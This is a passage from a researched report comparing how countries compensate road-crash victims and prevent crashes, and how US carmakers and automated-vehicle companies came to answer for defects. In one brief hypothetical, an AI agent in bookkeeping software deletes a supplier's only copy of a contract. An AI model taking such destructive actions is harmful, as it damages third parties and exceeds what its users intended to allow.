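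The act caps the keeper's no-fault liability at €5 million (nearly $6 million) for all deaths and injuries in one crash. If the victims' losses add up to more, each gets proportionally less. But the act allows other claims, so a victim who can prove negligence can seek more. The cap rises to €10 million when the car was driving itself. That makes sense, because the victim of an automated car may have no negligent driver to sue for losses above the cap.

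German law is less strict between two drivers. Courts divide the loss according to how far each vehicle caused the crash, and a keeper can escape liability by showing that even a driver who took every care could not have avoided the crash. This makes sense because drivers pose similar risks to one another. American law uses the same negligence rule whether the injured person is a driver or a pedestrian.

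France protects pedestrians more. The *Loi n° 85-677 du 5 juillet 1985* applies to any traffic accident that involves a motor vehicle, apart from trains and trams on their own tracks. Its main rule, as summarized in a bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, is that victims other than drivers receive compensation unless their own "inexcusable fault" was the sole cause of the accident.

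Few pedestrians behave badly enough to lose their claim. The Cour de cassation (1987), France's highest civil court, held that a fault is inexcusable only if it is deliberate, exceptionally grave, and exposes the person, for no good reason, to a danger they should have recognized. In one of its rulings that day, the court did not consider it inexcusable for a pedestrian to run out suddenly from behind a stationary van in busy traffic. Ben did much the same, but walking, so he would get his full $200,000.

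The Dutch rule lies between the German and French ones. A motorist who hits a careless pedestrian or cyclist usually has to pay at least half the loss, and all of it if the victim is under 14.

| Country | Ben's claim if Ana drove carefully | Ben's claim if Ana was speeding and Ben was a fifth at fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States (most states) | Nothing | $160,000, of which her insurer may pay only $25,000 |
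| Germany | $200,000 minus a share for his own fault, which could be large | About $160,000 |
| Netherlands | Usually at least $100,000 | At least $160,000 |
| France | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| New Zealand | Treatment, most of his lost wages and perhaps a lump sum, from a public fund | The same |

In the three European countries Ben would probably collect what he was owed, because the EU's high insurance minimum would easily cover his loss.

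Ana's insurer pays Ben and spreads the cost among motorists, who benefit from driving, which makes it less unfair to hold her liable when she did nothing wrong. Ben has no similar way to share his loss. Strict liability is also unlikely to make pedestrians much more careless, because they still risk serious injury whoever pays the hospital. The better objection is Goldberg and Zipursky's, that tort law should establish who wronged whom. Under the French rule, Ben is compensated without anyone deciding whether Ana drove well or badly.

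### New Zealand's public fund

New Zealand went further and abolished most lawsuits over injuries. *Negligence Liability for Personal Injury* (Todd, 2002) describes the royal commission that recommended this in 1967. The commission concluded that liability insurance had turned fault into a legal fiction and undermined the claim that the threat of damages made people careful. It also found that the outcomes of trials were a matter of luck, and that administration used up more than 40% of the money in the system.

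Since April 1974, a public fund in New Zealand has paid people who are injured in accidents on the road, at work or at home. In return, they cannot sue for compensation for injuries the fund covers. Ben would get his treatment and 80% of his lost wages, up to a weekly limit, which was NZ$1,341 in 2002. If the injury left him with a permanent impairment of at least 10%, he would also get a lump sum, which in 2002 was between NZ$2,500 and NZ$100,000. He would get nothing for pain. If he had died, the fund would have supported his dependants. Vehicle owners pay for crash injuries through a levy.

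Todd considers the scheme a substantial success that covers far more people than fault-based systems, at a cost that compares well with theirs. He also points out that people disabled by illness get much less than people disabled by accidents. The scheme works well for earners, he says, but some women who did not receive timely cancer treatment because a laboratory had misread their smears got very little.

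The bar on lawsuits frustrates many people who receive small benefits and want to hold the wrongdoer to account. They can still seek exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct, but the courts keep these awards moderate. The bar also protects people who did much worse than drive carelessly. In 2023 New Zealand's Supreme Court upheld it against a woman in the air force who had suffered abuse (Dierick, 2023, *Supreme Court upholds statutory bar on compensation for abused airforce staffer*).

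New Zealand's bar on compensation claims can also benefit manufacturers. In the English case *Allen & Ors v Depuy International Ltd*, a company accused of supplying defective products argued that the bar ruled out the claims against it. A family in New Zealand probably could not have brought a compensation lawsuit like the one that exposed the Chevrolet Cobalt's faulty ignition switch. A country that bars such lawsuits needs another way to find dangerous defects.

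### Sweden's Vision Zero

Sweden has paid crash victims without regard to fault since the 1970s. In 1997 its parliament adopted a separate prevention policy, Vision Zero, which aims for nobody to die or be seriously injured on the roads. Smart City Sweden's *Vision Zero* explains that the policy does not require an end to crashes. People will always make mistakes, so engineers should design roads and vehicles so that an ordinary mistake does not kill anyone.

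*Safe Traffic* (2021), a brochure on Vision Zero, says road users are still expected to obey the law. But when they don't, and someone is badly hurt, the people who design and run the road system are supposed to make it safer. An engineer following the policy could agree that a driver caused a crash and still conclude that the road needs fixing.

Speed matters most, because it largely determines whether a person survives being hit. Following the same approach, the European Transport Safety Council's *Ranking EU progress on road safety* (2026) recommends limits of 30 km/h (19 mph) in towns and 70 km/h (43 mph) on rural roads where nothing separates oncoming traffic. Engineers who want a higher limit on a rural road can put a barrier down the middle, so that a driver who falls asleep hits the barrier instead of a truck. They would probably think even the legal limit of 30 mph was too fast for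 Ana's street, where people cross between parked cars.

The Swedish authorities also collect the information they need to make such changes. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Vision Zero and ways to work* describes in-depth studies of fatal crashes and annual conferences where officials discuss whether safety indicators have improved. The pressure on carmakers is less direct, as the administration relies partly on buyers demanding safer cars, which it thinks has worked well. The 1997 resolution itself did not give victims a right to sue the road authority for a dangerous junction, and the designers' duty is mainly political.

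Swedish roads are now among the safest in the world. In the 1970s, more than 1,000 people a year died on them, according to the research centre SAFER. The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 213 deaths in 2024. Daily Baltic's *Estonia had Europe’s sixth-lowest road death rate in 2025* (2026) reports that Sweden and Norway had the lowest road death rates in Europe in 2025, at 19 per million people, compared with 34 in Germany and the Netherlands.

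It is harder to say how much of this is due to Vision Zero. Smart City Sweden credits it with halving deaths. But if deaths have roughly halved since the policy began in 1997, they must already have fallen a long way since the 1970s by that point. Better cars and medical care would have saved some lives anyway. From 2014 to 2024, deaths fell by 21% in Sweden, compared with 12% across the other countries in the International Transport Forum's data, excluding the United States, but they fell by 41% in both Norway and Poland.

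Sweden is also likely to miss its next target of at most 133 deaths in 2030. Deaths would have to fall by more than a third in six years, after falling by a fifth in the previous ten. Swedish policy also aims to eliminate serious injuries, and its record on those is worse. Sweden wants to cut them by a quarter by 2030, according to the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021), but the number recorded rose by 33% between 2015 and 2025. Better recording may explain part of the rise.

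### What national death rates can show

If making motorists pay without proof of fault greatly improved safety, countries with such rules should have safer roads. The table uses International Transport Forum data to compare road safety relative to distance driven.

| Country | Must an injured pedestrian prove fault? | Deaths per billion vehicle-km, 2024 | Change in deaths, 2014–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
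| Sweden | No | 2.6 | −21% |
| Britain | Yes | About 3 | −10% (whole UK) |
| Germany | No | 3.8 | −18% |
| Netherlands | No | 4.9 | +18% |
| France | No | 5.3 | −6% |
| New Zealand | No | 5.9 | 0% |
| United States | Usually | 7.8 (2023) | +20% |

Britain is the most useful comparison because its courts require proof of negligence, as American courts do, yet its roads are safer than those of every country in the table except Sweden. New Zealand compensates almost everyone injured in a crash, but its road death rate is more than twice Sweden's. The liability rule is therefore not the main thing that determines how many people die on the roads.

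These figures cannot show whether the rule has a smaller effect, because countries also differ in speed limits, roads, the cars people buy and how much they walk or cycle. The Dutch figure looks worse than it should because it includes cyclists' deaths, even from falls that involved no car, but doesn't account for how far people cycled. Even so, the Netherlands is the only sizeable European country with more road deaths per head than a decade ago, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Europe is moving at two speeds on road safety* (2026).

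The choice of measure also matters for the United States. Americans are almost six times as likely as Swedes to die on the road, but only three times as likely per kilometre driven, because they drive about twice as far. Zipper (2026), in *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric*, notes that Americans die on the road at more than twice the rate of Czechs per head of population. Per kilometre, the two countries have the same rate. The rate per head still matters because, if weak liability makes driving cheaper, as Shill argues, it could cause more deaths by increasing traffic, even if each kilometre is no more dangerous.

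To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would have to follow a place that changed its rule and compare it with similar places that did not. Researchers tried this with American no-fault insurance, but their findings conflicted on whether limits on lawsuits increased deaths. No-fault laws are also a poor guide to the effects of strict liability, because they removed only part of the right to sue, whereas strict liability increases what motorists owe.

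### Paying victims and fixing causes

New Zealand's politicians have argued about whether a compensation scheme should also prevent injuries. In 1998 a National Party government opened work-injury insurance to private insurers, hoping that competition and better-targeted premiums would encourage employers to make work safer. A Labour government reversed the change after a year. According to Todd, it saw no necessary connection between compensating victims and reducing accidents.

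Labour was right that paying for injuries does not guarantee preventing them. The fund can pay for Ben's leg, and for the next pedestrian's, while drivers keep doing 40 on the same street. It could use its claims records to find dangerous streets, but someone has to be responsible for making them safer. Sweden's engineers can rebuild the street without deciding whether Ana or Ben was more to blame. Rebuilding it would not pay Ben's medical bills, so Sweden also needs its insurance scheme.

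The absence of blame is weak evidence that a country has normalized road deaths if its officials investigate each death and change the road. Prompt payment is also weak evidence that it hasn't, because a country can pay every victim and still treat the deaths as routine.

The same could happen with AI agents. In the earlier example, an agent in a shop owner's bookkeeping software deleted a supplier's only copy of a contract. A compensation fund could pay the supplier within a week, but the agent could delete another supplier's files the week after because nobody had asked why it had permission to delete them. An investigator could find and remove that permission without deciding whether the shop owner, the bookkeeping company or the AI developer was at fault, but that would not compensate the supplier.

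## Ford, General Motors and the 1966 safety law: when carmakers became answerable

Swedish engineers look for the cause of a road death in the street and the car as well as the driver. Until the 1960s, American courts and safety officials concentrated on the driver, so carmakers seldom had to answer for their designs.

Jain (2004), in *Dangerous Instrumentality*, uses early court cases to explain why the law paid little attention to how cars were designed. In 1905 Percy Pybus, a 19-year-old without a license, drove a borrowed car into a group of children on an Atlanta street and killed nine-year-old Branch Lewis. The boy's mother sued the car's owner and the two men who ran the garage where he kept it. Her lawyers argued that a car was a "dangerous instrumentality", like dynamite or a vicious animal, so the people responsible for it should pay for any harm it did, but she lost. Judges came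 to treat the car as an ordinary object that became dangerous only when someone drove it badly, which left little reason to ask whether the maker could have built a car that did less damage.

Carmakers had a second protection, the rule of *privity*, under which an injured buyer could usually sue only the business that had sold him the product. In 1910 Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer in Schenectady, New York, and was later hurt when one of its wooden wheels collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and failed to inspect it. *Unmanageable Risks* (Clarke, 2005) notes that New York judges had already made exceptions to privity, including one for a poison that its maker had labeled as dandelion extract. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo extended this reasoning to cars. He wrote that a product likely to endanger life when carelessly made was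 "a thing of danger", and that its maker owed a duty of care to the people who would use it.

MacPherson could therefore sue Buick as well as the dealer. But the ruling helped injured people mainly when a part broke. According to Jain, judges still left carmakers to decide what counted as a good design.

### Whether a carmaker must design for crashes

MacPherson's wheel caused his accident. It took another fifty years for judges to deal seriously with cars that made an accident worse.

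Roy Evans died when another driver hit the left side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon and the side collapsed onto him. The car had an X-shaped frame with no rails along its sides. General Motors (GM) fitted side rails to some of its other cars, and had advertised them in a 1959 Oldsmobile as added protection against side impacts. Evans's widow sued, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected her claim by two votes to one in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966). The majority held that the intended purpose of a car did not include collisions, even if the maker could foresee them. It pointed out that GM also knew people sometimes drove into water, and nobody thought it had to fit pontoons. If the public wanted cars that were safe in a collision, the majority said, legislators should require them.

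Erling Larsen survived a head-on collision in a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair, but the impact drove the steering column back into his head. GM argued that it had no duty to make a car safer to crash in. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit disagreed in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). The judges cited an estimate by Jeffrey O'Connell, who later helped devise no-fault insurance, that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars would at some time be in a crash that injured or killed someone. A carmaker that knew this could not claim that crashes were outside the normal use of its product. It had to take reasonable care to limit the harm in a collision, though it did not have to build an accident-proof car.

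O'Connell's estimate refutes the pontoon argument, since very few cars end up in lakes. The argument about legislators is stronger, because a jury looking at one dead man and one missing rail does not see the other buyers who would have to pay for the rail, or the crashes in which a different frame might do worse. Judge Roger Kiley, who dissented in *Evans*, accepted that safety standards were normally a matter for legislators, and noted that the Senate was working on some. But he did not think a possible future standard was a reason to stop a widow from presenting her evidence.

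Most courts followed *Larsen*. Nebraska's Supreme Court chose it over *Evans* in *Friedrich v. Anderson* (1974), and the Seventh Circuit itself abandoned *Evans* in 1977. Carmakers became liable for the additional injury that a bad design causes. Suppose a driver hits a tree and would have broken his ribs in any car, but a badly designed steering column also fractures his skull. He can claim from the carmaker for his skull but not for his ribs.

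In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), a man injured by a speeding car argued that GM should not have made it capable of such speeds. His argument was close to the idea behind Cincinnati's speed governors in 1923. The Seventh Circuit rejected it, relying on *Evans*.

### Ralph Nader and the 1966 law

Congress was examining car safety before Ralph Nader became famous. At a Senate hearing in July 1965, Robert Kennedy got GM's executives to say that the company had spent about $1.25 million on safety research in a year when its profit was $1.7 billion.

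Nader, a lawyer in his early thirties, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* that November. He attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension could make a driver lose control in a turn, and an industry that put styling ahead of safety and blamed drivers for crashes. According to ABC 17 News, he also criticized the federal government for standards so lax that drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. GM responded by hiring private detectives to investigate his personal life. When this came out, GM's president apologized to him at a televised Senate hearing in March 1966. The scandal made Nader a national figure and made it much harder for the industry to oppose a safety law.

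President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. It required the federal government to set minimum safety standards for new cars and required carmakers to notify owners of safety defects, although Congress did not make carmakers repair the defects for free until 1974. A carmaker that met every standard could still face a lawsuit because, under the Act, compliance did not exempt it from liability.

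Regulators had to issue the first standards by January 31, 1967. According to *1978* (2006), a textbook chapter on the Pinto recall, Ford's managers met the regulators in 1966 and tried to convince them that "people and highway conditions" caused accidents. The first standards took effect in January 1968 anyway. They required seat belts, and steering columns that would not be pushed into the driver in a crash like Larsen's.

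### How many lives the standards have saved

*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), by NHTSA researchers, gives the most thorough estimate. It combines earlier evaluations of each safety technology with crash records from 1968 to 2019, and estimates that these technologies saved more than 860,000 lives. It attributes 552,174 of them, or 64%, to federal standards and the rest to equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, wrongly credits the standards with all 860,000.

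| Year | Lives saved by vehicle safety technology | Of these, due to federal standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1968 | 812 | 18% |
| 1984 | 4,869 | 40% |
| 1987 | 10,042 | 53% |
| 2000 | 22,247 | 67% |
| 2019 | 40,099 | 69% |

About 36,000 people died on American roads in 2019, so the toll would have been more than twice as high without these technologies. Simons and colleagues estimate that the equipment cost about $1 trillion over the 52 years, including the fuel needed to carry its weight. They value the benefits at $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion counting only economic losses and leaving out the value of life and health.

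These are estimates from a model. Jensen, a reporter for the news site FairWarning, quotes NHTSA's warning that no database has the information needed for an exact count. The division between standards and voluntary action is also uncertain, because carmakers fitted some equipment early in expectation of a rule and would eventually have fitted other equipment without one.

The number of lives saved doubled between 1984 and 1987, much faster than Americans replace their cars. This was probably because states began requiring people to wear the belts they already had, starting with New York in 1984. In an earlier study, NHTSA credited seat belts with more than 330,000 of the 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Drivers' behavior mattered, as the industry had always said, but belt laws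 could do little for people whose cars had no belts.

### People outside the car

The new rules did much less for pedestrians and cyclists. Jain describes two cases from the years before *Larsen* in which injured boys lost in court. Six-year-old Charles Hatch was walking along a California road without sidewalks when he collided with a parked Ford and lost an eye to its nine-inch radiator ornament. In Texas, seven-year-old David Kahn injured his head when he rode his bicycle into the sharp tail fin of a parked 1957 Dodge.

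California had a law against ornaments that stuck out past the grille, but the judges in Hatch's case held that it covered only people who sold or operated a car, and that nobody was operating this one. In Kahn's case the court said a carmaker did not have to make a parked car safe for a child to cycle into. That ruling seems less sensible given that the tail fin was decoration and Chrysler could have blunted it for very little money. A side rail, by contrast, adds cost and weight, which a court can weigh against the safety benefit.

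In *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc* (1973), a federal appeals court had "no doubt" that the company owed a duty to a bystander injured by a parked Volkswagen bus, because people would foreseeably park such vehicles where children played. Jain's 2004 claim that American law had still not extended carmakers' duty to pedestrians hurt by foreseeable design flaws is therefore too sweeping. But rulings like *Green* did not lead to a general redesign of the fronts of cars, and federal standards still did not cover pedestrian safety in 2020, as Shill pointed out. Car buyers had little reason to press for safer hoods, which protect other people.

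### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto is the best-known case of a carmaker putting profit before lives. Part of the popular story is wrong, but the true part still reflects badly on Ford.

Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Its engineers put the fuel tank behind the rear axle to suit the styling, which left only nine or ten inches of space to absorb an impact. In Ford's tests, a crash at 21 miles an hour drove the tank forward onto exposed bolts, which punctured it. In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind at around 30 miles an hour. Gray died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

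In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than cover a loss. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that amount in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). The court described changes, costing $15.30 per car, that would have kept the tank safe in a crash like Gray's. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. The court had to read the evidence in the light most favorable to the winning side, so its account is not neutral. Still, other evidence supported Copp, including a 1971 report on how much Ford would save by putting off even minimal repairs.

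Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had delayed improvements for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis showed they would cost more than they were worth. In the memo that became famous, Ford's analysts estimated that preventing certain fuel leaks would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million, and would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. Valuing each death at $200,000, they put the total benefit at $49.5 million.

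The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this story in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". According to a summary on Overlawyered, a blog critical of product lawsuits, the memo covered all American cars, not just the Pinto, and concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It contained no estimate of what Ford might owe in lawsuits. Ford wrote it for NHTSA in 1973, so it could not have influenced the design of a car that Gray bought in 1971. The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA.

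Mother Jones had blamed the Pinto for between 500 and 900 burn deaths. Schwartz put deaths in rear-end fires at 27, according to WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto*. He also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, although the car did worse than average in rear-end fires.

Schwartz's corrections show that people were angry about the wrong thing, though they do not clear Ford of selling a car that it knew had a weak fuel tank and could have improved cheaply. A responsible engineer should compare the cost of a repair with the lives it would save, but the memo valued those lives too low. The Department of Transportation valued a life saved at $9.1 million in 2013, or about $1.7 million in 1973 dollars. At that value, preventing the 180 deaths alone would have justified spending more than $300 million, over twice what the change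 would have cost.

Ford agreed to recall the Pinto in June 1978. Six people died in rear-impact Pinto fires before the repair parts were ready, according to the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. In August 1978 a van hit a Pinto near Elkhart, Indiana, and three young women burned to death. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, a charge that prosecutors rarely bring even against drivers. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote at the time that Ford got the trial moved about fifty miles to the small town of Winamac because of local prejudice.

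The jury acquitted Ford on March 13, 1980. The charge was narrow, because prosecutors had to show that Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair the car before the day of the crash. The judge also excluded NHTSA's crash tests from evidence, and the van driver had been speeding. The verdict therefore does not show that jurors thought the Pinto was safe. Ford faced at most $30,000 in fines, far less than it owed Grimshaw, but a conviction would have made the company a convicted criminal.

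### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in some GM cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Some GM engineers knew about the stalling roughly a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014. The parents of a woman who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt helped to expose the defect.

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes how GM's employees avoided dealing with safety problems. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done, knowing that nobody would do it. In the "GM salute", they folded their arms and pointed at one another. The company also told officials to avoid the word "defect".

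In 2014 NHTSA fined GM $35 million for failing to report the problem, the most the law allowed. By then GM had acknowledged 13 deaths. Valued at $9.1 million each, those deaths alone would have justified a penalty of $118 million. GM later set up a compensation fund, which accepted 124 death claims and paid about $595 million for deaths and injuries.

In September 2015 federal prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and with concealing the defect from regulators. Under a *deferred prosecution agreement*, they would drop the case if the company paid $900 million and kept to certain conditions for three years. GM complied, and the case ended in 2018 without a conviction. Prosecutors charged no individuals, including the 15 employees GM had dismissed. The lead prosecutor, Preet Bharara, said that federal law had a gap when it came to selling a car with a deadly defect. It would also have been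 hard to prove what any one person knew, because people at GM nodded at meetings and wrote little down.

Viscusi blames the courts for part of this culture. He argues that juries in the 1970s and 1980s punished Ford, Chrysler and GM for analyzing the costs and risks of their designs, so the companies stopped doing it. The 315-page investigation that GM commissioned mentions no safety study of the switch. This fits his argument, but careless managers might have avoided such studies anyway, and a company that hides a defect has reason to avoid them even without the Pinto case. Still, his worry applies to AI developers. If a company writes down how often it expects its agent to delete the wrong files, a jury may later see that document. It would be bad policy for companies that test their agents to face more legal risk than companies that don't.

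### What changed the cars

The Pinto's history helps separate the effects of regulation, publicity and lawsuits. Ford strengthened the fuel system on the 1977 model, when a federal standard for rear impacts took effect. The Mother Jones article appeared later in 1977 and the Grimshaw verdict came in 1978, so regulation changed new cars first. But nearly two million people were still driving older Pintos. NHTSA opened its investigation after the article, and the recall followed within a year.

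Regulation was slow, however. The government had first proposed that cars built in 1972 should withstand a 20-mile-an-hour impact without leaking much fuel, which the Pinto could not do. Had that rule taken effect on time, Ford would have had to strengthen the Pinto more than four years earlier than it did. (Even then the rule would not have covered Gray's car, which Ford built in October 1971.)

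Publicity could change car designs faster. Once the hearings had made a law inevitable, carmakers made dual brakes and collapsible steering columns standard on most 1967 models, before any federal rule required them. Publicity also puts pressure on carmakers through buyers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began its own crashworthiness tests in 1995 to push designs beyond the federal minimum, and it credits both federal standards and consumer ratings with making cars safer.

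But public opinion can also block a safety rule. In the 1970s, regulators and carmakers tried air bags, new kinds of belt, and *interlocks* that stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Drivers hated the interlocks, and in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring them. Jameson Wetmore, a historian of technology, argues that such failures still taught regulators and carmakers how to divide responsibility for safety, according to an abstract in Legal History Blog's *Delegating to the Automobile* (2015). Several of the ideas later succeeded.

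The evidence that lawsuits changed designs is weaker than the evidence for federal standards. By the time Larsen won his appeal in March 1968, a federal standard on steering columns had been in force for two months. Fear of punitive damages probably made carmakers more careful, but nobody has a count of lives saved by lawsuits comparable to the 552,174 for federal standards.

Lawsuits did more to uncover what companies knew. Grimshaw's case made Copp's testimony and Ford's crash tests public. In the Cobalt case, an engineer working for the dead woman's parents compared switches from different years and found that GM had quietly improved the switch without changing its part number. The unchanged number had made it much harder to see why older cars were failing and newer ones were not.

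## Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo: who has answered for crashes by automated cars

The dangerous part of the Chevrolet Cobalt was a switch, but the manufacturer of an automated car also supplies some or all of the driving, so a mistake that used to be the driver's can now be a fault in the product. Tesla's Autopilot is *driver assistance*, which means it steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves within set areas, with nobody at the wheel.

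### Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and brake if the software failed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The next day, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

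The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not prosecute anyone, published a much more critical account of Uber in 2019. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. But it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. They had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever the software was driving, and had delayed the software's hard braking by one second to avoid false alarms.

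The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser crime, endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum, and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

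Vasquez's lapse was worse than Ana's glance at the radio, because watching the road was Vasquez's whole job. But it was predictable. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber's engineers also had time to think about turning off the emergency brakes, whereas Vasquez's attention drifted. The civil case against Uber therefore looks strong. A criminal case would have been harder, because many people had each made a small part of the decision, as at General Motors.

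### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard but hit her, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, to which its normal response was to pull over.

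The human driver caused the first collision, and Cruise might have survived the crash if it had been open about the second. Its executives told reporters about the hit-and-run driver but not about the dragging. They played a video for regulators over a poor internet connection without mentioning the dragging at the end, and the company's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the crash.

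Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and $112,500 to the state's utilities commission. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement like the one General Motors had signed. Prosecutors charged the company over the report, but they charged nobody at Cruise over the injury. Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. The chief executive resigned, Cruise dismissed nine other senior people, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

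### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. McGee got a ticket for careless driving.

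McGee settled with the victims, who then took Tesla to trial. They argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

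After the verdict, Tesla accused the plaintiffs of blaming the car even though the driver "from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility" (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*). The same report says Tesla had failed to produce key evidence about the crash, then said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there. As in the Pinto and Cobalt cases, the lawsuit exposed information that the company had not disclosed.

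The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled yet. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, told the court that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. That objection is weak if the standard features are inadequate, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap safeguard. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share, the company would owe about $170 million in total instead of $243 million.

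### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs by far the largest American robotaxi service. *Rise of the machines* (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who wrote it, work for IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, so the study does not depend on Waymo's analysis, although it uses the company's mileage figures.

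Comparing Waymo's reported crashes directly with those of human drivers would have been unfair to Waymo. Companies had to report any contact to NHTSA, even a car scraping its underside on a parking lot entrance, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all companies, only 22% of 736 incidents met that standard.

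| | Driverless Waymo cars | Human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven | About 50 million | About 222 billion |
| Police-reportable crashes | 64 | 901,525 |
| Crashes per million miles | About 1.3 | About 4.1 |

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and they caused or may have caused only 10 of the 64 crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports that injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little.

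In more recent figures, which run through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars are very probably safer than the average driver on city streets, since studies using different methods have reached similar results.

The figures are less informative about freeways, where Waymo made no driverless trips during the IIHS study. Freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The injury figures also make Waymo look slightly safer than it is, because 31 of the 64 cars that crashed had nobody inside who could be hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo would compare less well with careful, sober ones.

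Empty cars also affect the comparison. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. If about half of its miles had been empty during the IIHS study too, its crash rate per mile with a passenger would have been twice its rate per mile driven. Its advantage over someone driving their own car would shrink from 68% to about 36%. This estimate is rough, and a comparison with human taxis, which also drive around empty, would be fairer. But the empty miles matter for the total number of crashes if robotaxis add traffic.

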